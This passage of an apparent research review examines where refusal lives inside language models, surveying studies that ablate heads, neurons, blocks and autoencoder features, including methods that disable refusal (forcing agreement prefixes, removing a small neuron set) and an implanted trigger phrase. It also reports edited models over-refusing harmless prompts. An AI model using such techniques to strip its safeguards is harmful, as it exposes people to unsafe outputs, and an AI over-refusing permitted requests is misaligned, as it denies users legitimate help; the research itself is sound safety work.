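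Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reaches a similar conclusion about the refusal direction using OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model has a cosine of 0.155 with the refusal direction of the finished chat model. Random directions with matching statistics rarely exceed 0.07, so a weak precursor exists. It did not move closer to the final direction during late pretraining, where the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints. Both directions came out almost the same from different halves of the prompts, so noise does not explain the low cosine. By this measure, alignment training builds most of the refusal direction.

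The refusal direction is a difference between average activations, so it can change without new neurons if the same neurons, with the same output vectors, become active on different prompts. Liu and colleagues propose that alignment training does this by changing attention heads so that they send a signal of harm to existing neurons. When they compared the weights of Qwen2.5-7B before and after alignment training, all the changes above their threshold were in the attention blocks, and none were in their 50 neurons. The base model already had a logit gap of about 4 in favour of refusal, and training raised it to about 16. The weight comparison depends on the threshold, though, because many small changes in the feed-forward weights could add up to a large effect.

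Zhou and colleagues in effect tested this idea in another model when they put the base model's attention weights back into Llama-2-chat. The swap barely reduced refusals, though it should have made the model comply if alignment training had taught it to refuse mainly by changing its attention weights. At least in Llama-2, then, the changes that produce refusal must lie largely outside the attention weights, and most of the other weights are in the feed-forward blocks.

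## The case that refusal is spread over redundant components

Refusal may instead depend on many heads and neurons that each make it slightly more likely. If there are more of them than refusal requires, removing the few ranked highest should change little.

Arditi and colleagues encountered this possibility early, when they searched for a refusal circuit with patching methods, gained little insight, and turned to directions instead. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they suggest in hindsight that the search yielded little because models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, which seems to adjust existing circuits, or nudge activations towards certain regions, more than it builds new circuits.

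Redundancy could protect refusal through simple surplus or through self-repair. As an example of surplus, suppose 40 components each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 10. Removing ten components lowers the score to 30, so the model still refuses. It stops refusing only after 30 components are removed. With self-repair, other components increase their output after the removal, so the score falls less than expected. An unchanged refusal rate fits both explanations, so researchers also have to measure the score to tell them apart.

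### Removing heads and layers one at a time

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, searched Qwen2.5-1.5B for any attention head that refusal depends on. Kwon ablated the model's 336 heads (28 layers of 12) one at a time and counted refusals by string matching. The intact model refused essentially every harmful request, and ablating any single head didn't lower the rate. Ablating an entire attention layer in the middle of the network also left refusal at 100%.

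A null result like this can come from a bug that prevents the ablation. Kwon therefore measured how far the ablations moved the next-token logit vector. The distance was about 23 for a single head and about 123 for a whole attention layer, so the ablations did change the computation.

Larger ablations eliminated refusals, but only because they made the model write gibberish. This happened when Kwon ablated the first attention layer or all attention layers. With all of them ablated, the model produced the same string for every prompt, harmful or harmless. String matching would count this as a complete loss of refusal, so studies that remove many components need to check that the answers still make sense. Forcing the model to begin its answer with agreement was the only intervention that stopped refusal and left the text fluent. Kwon concludes that refusal is spread out inside the model but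 easy to disrupt at the start of the response.

Model size does not seem to explain the result. In Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters and heavy safety training, no single-component ablation selectively removed refusal either, although ablating the input layer lowered it somewhat.

However, when a model refuses every prompt, ablating a head can weaken refusal considerably without making the model comply with any of them, and the size of a logit change doesn't show whether refusal became less likely. The result also conflicts less with the evidence for safety heads than it appears to, because Zhou and colleagues' large effect in Llama-2 came from flattening a head's attention rather than deleting its output.

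Kwon did not test MLP neurons, and refusal in this model may depend on them. When Herring and colleagues zeroed 0.1% of the same model's neurons, it lost most of its refusals. That result is only suggestive because there was no random-neuron control, but a model could keep refusing without any one head and still depend on a small set of neurons to refuse.

Removing heads in groups can also leave refusal mostly intact. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, removed up to 20 heads together in each of three models and flipped at most one refusal. However, they ranked heads by attention to the system prompt, so the null result may reflect the ranking. A head that attends strongly to the system prompt does not necessarily detect harmful requests or write along the refusal direction.

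### Editing heads in a mixture-of-experts model

In a mixture-of-experts model, most feed-forward blocks consist of many separate networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied such a model, Sarvam-30B, which reasons in English and several Indian languages. The model complies with some harmful requests in Indian languages that it would refuse in English, and Kompella and Mahajan looked for the smallest intervention that would make it refuse them.

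Gradient times activation estimates how much each block contributes to the logit of a refusal token. In the last layer, the feed-forward block contributed +9.5 and the attention block −8.9, while all other layers were close to zero. The attention block works against refusal, so weakening it should make the model refuse more.

Weakening the whole block made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only one of 35 harmless ones. It also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by 9%. Editing only the highest-ranked heads in the block did not increase refusals. The model refused none of the requests when the top four were ablated, and 3% after a narrower edit to the top eight, the same share as without any edit.

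One explanation is that the block's suppression of refusal is spread over many heads, so no small group accounts for much of it. But the comparison is uneven, because most answers in the head tests reached the length limit before the model had committed to refusing or complying, while answers in the whole-block test could finish. Kompella and Mahajan call the head test weaker for this reason. Moreover, these heads suppress refusal, and the components that produce it could be more concentrated.

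The second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar arrangement. A late feed-forward block contributed +10.2 to refusal and an earlier attention block contributed −10.2. The attention block acts through later layers, so it was almost invisible in the direct contributions to the logit. Amplifying the feed-forward contribution raised refusal to at most 59% before the text became incoherent, so the same edit can be more useful in one model than in another even when the attribution pattern is similar.

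### Dormant features that take over

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found direct evidence of self-repair in refusal. For each harmful prompt, they selected sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, starting with those closest to the refusal direction and adding more until ablating them broke refusal. They then kept only the features that affected the probability of "I" as the first word of the answer, which tracks refusal well. Across all prompts, this left 2,538 features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating them broke refusal on about 33% of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

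Many of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Ablating an inactive feature should do nothing, since it replaces zero with zero. Yet when Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features, the number of prompts on which the model stopped refusing fell from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama. The inactive features must have switched on once the active ones were ablated, and helped sustain refusal in their place.

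A gradient ranking can miss such a backup entirely. Suppose that on harmful prompts a main component contributes $a = 5$ to the refusal score and a backup contributes

$$b = \max(0,\; 4 - a)$$

On harmless prompts, the main component's contribution $a$ and the backup's contribution $b$ are both zero. The model refuses when $a + b$ exceeds 3. In an ordinary run on a harmful prompt, $a$ is 5 and $b$ is zero, so gradient times activation gives the main component a score of 5 and the backup a score of zero. Attribution patching also gives the backup a score of zero, because $b$ is the same on both kinds of prompt. When the main component is removed, $b$ rises to 4, so the total falls only from 5 to 4 and the model still refuses. Removing the backup alone changes nothing. The model stops refusing only when both are removed, but neither the ranking nor the single ablations would give a researcher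 a reason to try that pair.

Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen active features broke refusal on five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama, so the features that Prakash and colleagues found were not arbitrary. It is less clear that the dormant features are dedicated backups for refusal. In Llama, 74% of them became active on formatting tokens, almost always the token that marks the start of the text, and about 31% had descriptions related to punctuation and programming. Some may be reacting to the ablation itself. To test their role, the researchers forced the dormant features on while the models answered harmless requests. Gemma warned that meditation was harmful and, with stronger activation, refused to discuss it. Llama only produced garbled sentences containing the word "no".

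The counts also depend on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite an estimate that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their features. A feature can also receive input from many heads and neurons, so a switch between features doesn't show which of them produced it.

Self-repair also requires later layers that can compensate for the ablated component, which may be why Liu and colleagues saw none after ablating neurons near the end of Qwen3-4B. Self-repair is more plausible for components in early and middle layers, because many layers follow them.

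### Several refusal directions

Refusal could also be redundant in its representation. If every refusal passes through one direction, that direction is a bottleneck, however many components write to it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averaging activations, and found several independent ones.

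They also found what they call concept cones, which are multi-dimensional regions of directions that mediate refusal. Mathematically, a cone built from directions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2 + \dots + \lambda_k r_k, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

so with two directions it also includes all those in between. The difference of means is a single vector and can't describe such a region by itself. Joad and colleagues likewise looked for sparse autoencoder features that different kinds of refusal share and features specific to one kind.

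Two orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. Removing $r_1$ from the residual stream at one layer leaves the projection onto $r_2$ unchanged at that layer, but later blocks read the altered stream and may write less along $r_2$. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduce representational independence, a stricter condition that accounts for both linear effects and nonlinear ones like these.

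Kwon approached the same question by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with ones it answered. Since every request was harmful, a direction that separates the two groups should reflect the decision to refuse more than the detection of harm. Under a weak push towards agreement, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 requests and answered 29. The best single direction separated these groups with an AUC of 0.73. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A linear probe trained on all coordinates reached about 0.85.

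The size of this gap is uncertain with only 70 requests, but the probe also did better than a single direction in Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It had no advantage in SmolLM2-1.7B, which refused only 63% of plain harmful requests. Kwon suggests that weakly enforced refusal may not need several dimensions.

One head can write to several directions at once, and thousands of neurons can write to the same direction, so the number of directions does not determine the number of components. Concept cones are therefore evidence against a single bottleneck in the residual stream, but they do not show how many heads and neurons a researcher would have to remove.

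### Counting blocks and connections

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, counted the attention and MLP blocks that build the refusal direction. Each block is far larger than a head or neuron. They chose the layer where removing the refusal direction from the residual stream worked best, then tested which earlier blocks' outputs they had to remove it from to get the same result. They left the rest of each block's output intact.

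They started with all earlier blocks and dropped the least necessary ones one at a time. They judged each step first by the projection onto the refusal direction, and later by the share of harmful requests that produced answers the classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled harmful. They stopped when dropping any further block would have lowered this share by more than five percentage points. The table gives results on 512 separate test prompts.

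| Model | Blocks kept | Share of earlier blocks | Effect retained | Harmful answers when treating only the other blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Siu and colleagues conclude that models do not encode refusal diffusely. When several removals were equally good, choosing among them at random still left a stable core of 8 to 12 blocks, and the blocks left out had little effect in two of the four models. In Phi-4-Mini, treating every earlier block lowered the score on the knowledge test MMLU by 22.4 points, while treating the selected blocks along about half of the residual stream's coordinates lowered it by 2.0. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, and MLP contributions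 were smaller and more spread out.

The same figures are also consistent with considerable redundancy. Ten to thirteen blocks contain many heads and tens of thousands of neurons. The selected blocks account for only 50 to 63% of the refusal direction, and the rest comes from many small contributions that the search discarded. Either refusal fails well before its whole signal is gone, or the remaining blocks contribute less to the signal once the selected blocks' part is removed. In Qwen3-4B, treating only the discarded blocks still led to harmful answers on about a third of the prompts, so refusal can sometimes be broken without treating the selected blocks.

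Liu and colleagues' 50 neurons are also in Qwen3-4B, but they are in the last fifth of the network, well after the blocks that Siu and colleagues examined. Many components could therefore build the refusal signal in the first half of a model, and a few neurons near the end could turn it into words. If so, refusal would look concentrated in a ranking based on the final logits and spread out in one based on a middle-layer projection.

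Cheng and colleagues counted connections in the later part of the network, from the layer where they added or subtracted a refusal direction onwards. They kept the changes caused by steering on a chosen set of edges $C$ and reset all other edges to their unsteered values. With $m$ for the difference in logits between the steered and unsteered next tokens, $M$ for all edges and $\emptyset$ for none, they define faithfulness as

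$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Reaching a faithfulness of 0.85 required about 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma 2 2B (10%), 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B (11%) and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B (8%). The unselected edges recovered almost none of the effect, and random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of it. Three ways of obtaining the steering direction gave sets of edges that overlapped by about 90% or more, although the directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42.

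Cheng and colleagues, too, read this as evidence for specific subnetworks. A tenth of the edges is a small share of the network, but in the larger models it is still thousands of connections. The experiment also traces a signal that the researchers injected, and a model's own refusal of a harmful prompt might reach the output through additional connections.

### Joint effects that single ablations miss

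Defenders of a compact mechanism can reply that removing one component at a time is not a fair test. The mechanism in the example above has only two components, yet it appears to survive when either is ablated alone. Similarly, removing Liu and colleagues' neurons, or the heads in studies that delete them outright, had little effect until enough of them were gone. Siu and colleagues began with all blocks and worked backwards partly because a search that adds one block at a time undervalues blocks that matter only in combination.

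Testing every combination of heads is impractical, since the 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B form 56,280 pairs and about 35 billion groups of five. Researchers need a ranking to decide which groups to try, and different rankings often lead to different components. If ablating a group doesn't remove refusal, then refusal may be spread over redundant components, or the ranking may have led researchers to the wrong group.

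This reply weakens the null results but doesn't prove that a small group exists. If a researcher has to remove 50 heads before refusal breaks, then refusal was redundant with respect to the first 49. Whether 50 components count as a small group depends on the unit, since 50 heads are a noticeable share of a model's heads, while 50 neurons are a tiny fraction of its neurons.

### Fine-tuning can concentrate or spread refusal

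Both sides could be right about different models. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the way a model learns to refuse affects where refusal is located. They trained a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen base model with each of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds written reasoning that justifies each decision to refuse or comply. ORPO, a preference method, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

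Positive patching effects mark components that support refusal, and negative effects mark those that suppress it. After SFT, the most influential component in Llama was one late attention head, which suppressed refusal with an effect of −0.33. After reasoning-augmented training, one late MLP block dominated instead, with an effect of +0.90. ORPO spread the effect over several MLP blocks.

In Gemma, by contrast, all the tested components supported refusal to a similar degree with SFT and ORPO, between +0.24 and +0.47. Such scores are usually scaled so that 1 is the full difference between a harmful and a harmless prompt. If these are too, any five of the components would add up to more than the whole effect, so their contributions must overlap. With reasoning-augmented training, the contributions were much less even, and MLP blocks dominated. In Qwen, MLP blocks mattered most with all three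 methods, and attention heads had minor roles.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to make the Gemma SFT model safer by steering a single influential head. The share of successful attacks hardly changed, which they attribute to compensation by other heads with similar effects. This fits their claim that the mechanism is redundant, although they did not measure the compensation. Steering one head in the Llama SFT model instead made it repeat questions and loop on a single token, so the experiment could not show whether a more concentrated mechanism is easier to control.

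These results may explain why one kind of ablation can succeed in Llama and fail in Gemma, as it did for Liu and colleagues. However, developers' own chat models go through longer and more varied training than the models in this comparison, and Nguyen and colleagues tested only one size from each family. They also could not fully match the training data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so they trained it on 11,179 prompts and the other methods on 20,000. Some measurements were unstable. When they ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

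Spreading refusal evenly did not by itself make a model safe. Gemma had a similarly even pattern after SFT and after ORPO, but the SFT version gave harmful answers to 31.0% of StrongREJECT prompts and the ORPO version to none. Both versions refused about a third of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The version with the less even pattern refused 0.8% of those harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 7.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts.

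## Whether attribution scores predict the effect of ablation

An ablation test of refusal is only as informative as the ranking used to choose which components to remove. In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues published an audit that checks several rankings by comparing them with the measured effects of ablation.

### Seven rankings of weight rows

The audit ranks rows of weight matrices, not MLP neurons. Each row produces one output of its matrix, and zeroing the row silences that output. The five base models in the audit have 1 to 12 billion parameters and 377,000 to 3.5 million rows.

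Eswar and colleagues compared seven rules for ranking rows, which they call selectors. Three use attribution: a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients with 16 steps, and a consensus that averages each row's ranks under the other two. The other four are random order, the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output (mean activation), and Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input.

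The first test concerns general language ability, not refusal. For each selector, the researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked share $k$ of all rows and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. In a separate run they zeroed the highest-ranked share instead. The validity gap is the difference:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{PPL}_{\text{highest-ranked zeroed}}(k) - \text{PPL}_{\text{lowest-ranked zeroed}}(k)$$

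A good ranking should give low perplexity in the first run and high perplexity in the second, so the gap between them should be large. Both runs zero the same number of rows, and Eswar and colleagues reason that any damage common to both cancels out.

They also measured how repeatable each ranking was by computing it from 8 text samples and again from 128. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows zeroed. The intact model's perplexity is 10.6.

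| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Perplexity, lowest-ranked zeroed | Perplexity, highest-ranked zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Wanda and mean activation gave the two most repeatable rankings, but these were among the least valid. Zeroing the rows they ranked as least important destroyed the model. Both scores depend mostly on the weights and on how active a row is in general, which hardly changes from one text to another, so they are stable whether or not they track importance. More data made Wanda's ranking worse. In the first run, the model's perplexity after ablation rose from about 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with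 128 when rows were ranked by Wanda, but fell from 123 to 98 when they were ranked by integrated gradients.

This limits what repeatability can prove about safety neurons. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same neurons with different random seeds, and Liu and colleagues did so with different prompts. These results are unlikely to be due to noise, but a ranking that consistently measures the wrong thing would also be repeatable. Both studies also intervened on the neurons they found, which provides stronger evidence.

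The validity gap is a crude measure. Guessing uniformly among Llama-3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and every value in the last column is worse than that. Those values dominate the gap. Mean activation gets a gap of about 791,000, although the rows it ranks as dispensable are in fact essential. Random order, which should give a gap near zero, gives −117,000 here and about −3 billion in Gemma-3-12B. Taking logarithms before subtracting would help, giving gaps of 9.6 for integrated gradients, 9.2 for LRP, 1.9 for mean activation and −0.2 for random order.

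LRP also does less well than its perplexity suggests. The intact model's average accuracy on eight standard tests is 0.671. Zeroing the lowest-ranked 10% of rows left 0.584 with integrated gradients, but 0.325 with LRP and 0.313 with random order. In a layer-matched control, zeroing random rows in the same layers as LRP's lowest-ranked 30% raised perplexity to 459, which is less than zeroing LRP's own choice did. For integrated gradients, the control reached 1,301, compared with 98 for the chosen rows. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B. LRP therefore beat random order at finding dispensable rows by choosing the right layers, while integrated gradients also chose the right rows within them.

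### Installing refusal by removing rows

A ranking that finds rows important for language in general may still fail to find those that matter for refusal. For their second test, Eswar and colleagues applied the selectors to the output-level safety score, the average logit of refusal openings minus that of compliance openings. Attribution gives each row $i$ a signed relevance $R_i(x)$ on prompt $x$, which is negative if the row pushes towards compliance. They kept only the negative part, averaged it over each kind of prompt, converted the averages to percentile ranks within the layer, and subtracted:

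$$C_i = \text{rank}_l\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\max(-R_i, 0)]\big) - \text{rank}_l\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\max(-R_i, 0)]\big)$$

A row that promotes compliance equally on all prompts scores about zero. A row at the 90th percentile on harmful prompts and the 20th on harmless ones scores 0.7. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for rows that matter for predicting ordinary text, and zeroed the rows with the highest remaining scores. The edit should therefore make the model refuse harmful requests it used to answer.

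The prompts come from CAST, a dataset that pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones in five domains. Eswar and colleagues used 64 pairs for the ranking, tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and used a classifier to label refusals. For each selector and domain, they tried a grid of settings and kept the one that made the model refuse the most harmful prompts, provided that it refused at most 10% of the harmless ones and its perplexity stayed below 100. They seem to have chosen the settings on the test prompts, which makes the best refusal rates somewhat optimistic. Neighbouring settings gave rates about 0.1 to 0.2 lower.

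The unedited Llama-3.1-8B chat model refused 48.8% of hateful requests and only 2.4% of harmful legal ones. Zeroing the rows chosen by the three attribution selectors raised refusal on hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, and the edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Zeroing the rows chosen by mean activation lowered refusal on hate to 12.4%, so this ranking failed on refusal as well as on language.

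The next table compares LRP's rows with layer-matched random rows in the same model and shows the edits' side effects. The refusal rates come from a second scoring run and differ slightly from those in the first. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless prompts that look harmful. The unedited model refused about 30% of them and had 51% accuracy on the arithmetic test GSM8K.

| Domain | Refusal, LRP rows zeroed | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | Refusal on OR-Bench-Hard | Change in GSM8K accuracy, points |
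|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.78 | −22 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.88 | −32 |
| Adult content | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.68 | −28 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.62 | −51 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.68 | −51 |

The controls fall far short of LRP's selection in every domain. The comparison is most informative for hate and crime, where the edits zeroed 2% of the rows, compared with 10% for medical and legal prompts. Zeroing a random 10% of rows in the base version of this model raised its perplexity above 20,000, so the medical and legal controls may have been unable to write anything coherent, including a refusal. Even for hate and crime, LRP's selection also had the advantage of a penalty that spared rows that matter for language. A closer control would pick random rows that matter equally little for language.

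The edits also made the model refuse many more requests that it should have answered. On OR-Bench-Hard, the refusal rate rose to between 57% and 88% across the attribution selectors. The matched harmless prompts in CAST did not reveal this because few of them closely resemble harmful requests. The edits for hate and crime also lowered arithmetic accuracy by 22 to 34 points.

On medical and legal prompts, LRP's edits left the model unable to do arithmetic and cut its MMLU score by about 45 points. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to the number of rows edited, not to the selector. They explain that fewer rows distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in these domains, so installing refusal takes a larger edit. But the choice of selector does affect the damage. Integrated gradients reached refusal rates of 0.576 and 0.540 in these domains by zeroing only 1% of rows, with a perplexity of 13,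 compared with 40 and 50 for LRP's edits, although arithmetic still fell by 33 and 45 points.

### Different rows with the same effect

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, although their lists had little in common. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap between the top 1% of rows on each list with the Jaccard index, the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on either. The index was between 3% and 6% in all four chat models and all five domains, so each list shared roughly 6 to 11% of its rows with the other. For LRP and a random list, the index was about 0.5%. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace, where many different sets of rows are enough to install it.

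Counting rows may exaggerate the difference between the two methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, 78% of LRP's top rows belonged to $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $W_{\text{up}}$, and zeroing a neuron's row in either matrix silences that neuron. If one method selects the row in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and the other selects the matching row in $W_{\text{up}}$, the lists differ but ablation has the same effect. This can't explain the whole difference, because LRP's rows in that model were mostly in middle and late layers, while integrated gradients selected more from early ones.

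More importantly for the dispute, these rows promote compliance. Removing them makes a model refuse more, which doesn't show what keeps it refusing. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to a refusal score, twelve others subtract 1 each, and the model refuses when the score is positive. The score is −2, so the model complies. Zeroing any three of the twelve raises the score to 1, and the model refuses. The twelve could be split into four sets of three, and zeroing any one set would make the model refuse, yet refusal would depend entirely on the one neuron that adds 10.

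Eswar and colleagues call a selector faithful if zeroing its rows produces the intended effect and zeroing random rows in the same layers doesn't. They don't claim that the rows are necessary or unique, and they warn against treating a selector's top rows as the mechanism. Their results support using attribution to find an edit that works, but can't show whether ablating the components that most promote refusal would end it.

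### Late contributions and early effects in reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, April 2026) found the opposite when it compared attribution with patching in two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Reward models grade answers, and developers use the grades to train language models. A reward model has the structure of a language model, except that its last step projects the final residual-stream vector $h$ onto one fixed direction to give a single number, $r = w_r^{\top}h + b_r$.

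The attribution score of each attention or MLP block $c$ is its direct contribution $w_r^{\top}o_c$, computed without a gradient. On pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, the late MLP blocks had the largest contributions. The last MLP block was among the top ten of the 64 blocks in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for each model and each of three qualities (helpfulness, safety and correctness). For the patching test, Nadaf replaced one block's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and measured the change in reward.

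Attribution and patching ranked the blocks differently. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork reward model, the last three MLP blocks contributed 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP blocks, at 30.3 and 11.5, and the first attention block, at 6.1. For correctness, patching attention blocks in the middle layers had the largest effects. Across all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and those of the patching effects averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in the other model, ArmoRM. These averages are rough because Nadaf patched only one pair of answers for each quality, and the six correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125.

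Part of the disagreement comes from how the two measures are defined. A block's direct contribution excludes its effects through later blocks, which account for almost all of what the first layers do. It also measures how much the block adds to the reward of a single answer, whereas patching measures the effect of the difference between two answers. If the last MLP block adds 5.6 to the reward of both answers, its contribution is large, but swapping its outputs changes nothing. Nadaf offers another explanation, that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP block changes. This seems implausible for the last block, since only the final normalisation comes after it.

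Patching can also exaggerate effects. The preferred and rejected answers are different texts, so replacing the first block's output throughout an answer garbles the model's information about which words the answer contains. The effect of 30.3 is almost five times the average reward difference of 6.4 between the two answers on helpfulness pairs, so the patch evidently did more than make the model treat a good answer like a bad one.

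The study is therefore evidence mainly against rankings by projection, such as the ranking of heads in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. Attribution patching avoids both definitional problems because it uses the difference between two prompts and its gradient includes an estimate of indirect effects. It is still subject to the errors of a linear approximation, especially where the score is saturated.

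### Selecting refusal features

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different selectors find the autoencoder features that refusal depends on in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test used 100 harmful prompts from each of three public collections, and each selector chose 20 features per prompt. The researchers then reversed the sign of those features' activations, and a classifier judged whether the model's answer was harmful.

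The first selector took the features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. The second took those whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, much as Herring and colleagues select neurons. The third used attribution patching, with integrated gradients over ten steps. The fourth kept the ten features in each layer closest to the refusal direction, then ranked them by attribution patching.

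Only the combined selector worked well in both models. Similarity alone worked in Llama but failed in Gemma, probably because it favoured features near the layer the refusal direction came from. Attribution patching alone did poorly. Its score compared the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal, with that of the first token the model produced after the researchers removed the refusal direction. In Gemma, the top features by this score often concerned creativity or programming syntax. These features may well have affected the choice between those two tokens, but they had little to do with whether the model went on to refuse.

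Reversing the features chosen by the activation-difference selector did the most damage. In Gemma, it cut GSM8K accuracy from 62.2% to 23.2%, while reversing the other selectors' features left it between 57.6% and 60.1%. A feature can respond strongly to harmful prompts and still serve many other purposes.

Yeo and colleagues selected features on the same prompts they used for evaluation, so their results do not show how well the selected features would work on new requests. The combined selector's success is also partly expected, because it considers only features close to a direction whose removal was already known to stop refusal. Attribution patching's failure when used alone is more informative. It shows that a gradient can accurately predict ablation's effect on the score even when the score is a poor measure of refusal. An ablation test that measured only the same token probabilities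 would not have revealed this problem.

### Optimising a set instead of ranking components

Even perfect scores for individual components can miss sets of components that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* criticises existing safety studies for using scores designed for one particular setting, relying on slow and unstable searches, and finding isolated heads or neurons where a complete circuit is needed. It instead searches for the whole set at once.

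Each head or neuron $u$ gets a switch $m_u$ that multiplies its output. The switch is 1 if $\text{sigmoid}(z_u)$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and 0 otherwise, where $z_u$ is a number learned by gradient descent. Since a hard switch has no useful gradient, the backward pass treats it as if it were the smooth sigmoid. The general objective is

$$\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y \mid x)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_u m_u$$

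where $p$ is the prediction of the full model and $p_m$ that of the model with some components switched off. The first term keeps the two predictions close, and the second keeps the number of active components small. For safety, the researchers learned two sets of switches together: one for a small circuit that refuses harmful requests, and one for a large remainder that keeps its other abilities but no longer refuses. They trained the switches on 100 examples.

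The table shows the effect of removing the identified components from Llama-3.1-8B. The test prompts either resembled the training prompts or came from AgentHarm, a separate benchmark. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

| Removed | Harmful answers, similar prompts | Harmful answers, AgentHarm | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 7.9% | – |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | −5.5 |
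| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | −10.4 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.5 |

Removing a small share of neurons worked better than removing a much larger share of heads, and it did less harm to general knowledge. This model has a small set of neurons whose removal ends refusal, so if removing the neurons ranked highest doesn't end it, the ranking may be at fault.

Finding such a set doesn't prove that refusal normally depends on those neurons alone. The optimisation searches a very large number of combinations for one that ends refusal, and it may succeed by disrupting the model in an unusual way. The main experiments include no random set of the same size and no direct comparison with a fixed scoring rule. Using Llama Guard as the judge is another weakness, because Yeo and colleagues found that it often labels nonsensical answers as unsafe. But the modest fall in MMLU suggests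 that most answers were still coherent.

The evidence that the small circuit can produce refusals by itself is weaker. With only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons left active, Llama gave no harmful answers, but a model that could no longer write would also give none. The removal test used different proportions, so the two experiments concern different sets of components, although *SafeSeek* calls both the safety circuit.

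The same researchers also tried the method on a behaviour they had implanted by fine-tuning Llama to refuse ordinary requests whenever a certain phrase appeared. Removing 0.42% of neurons, now counting those in attention blocks too, cut these refusals from 100% to zero, while accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. When they trained with smooth switches instead of hard ones, the refusals also disappeared, but the model lost its ability to do arithmetic, a difference that the refusal count alone would not have shown.

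### Using a ranking without an ablation test

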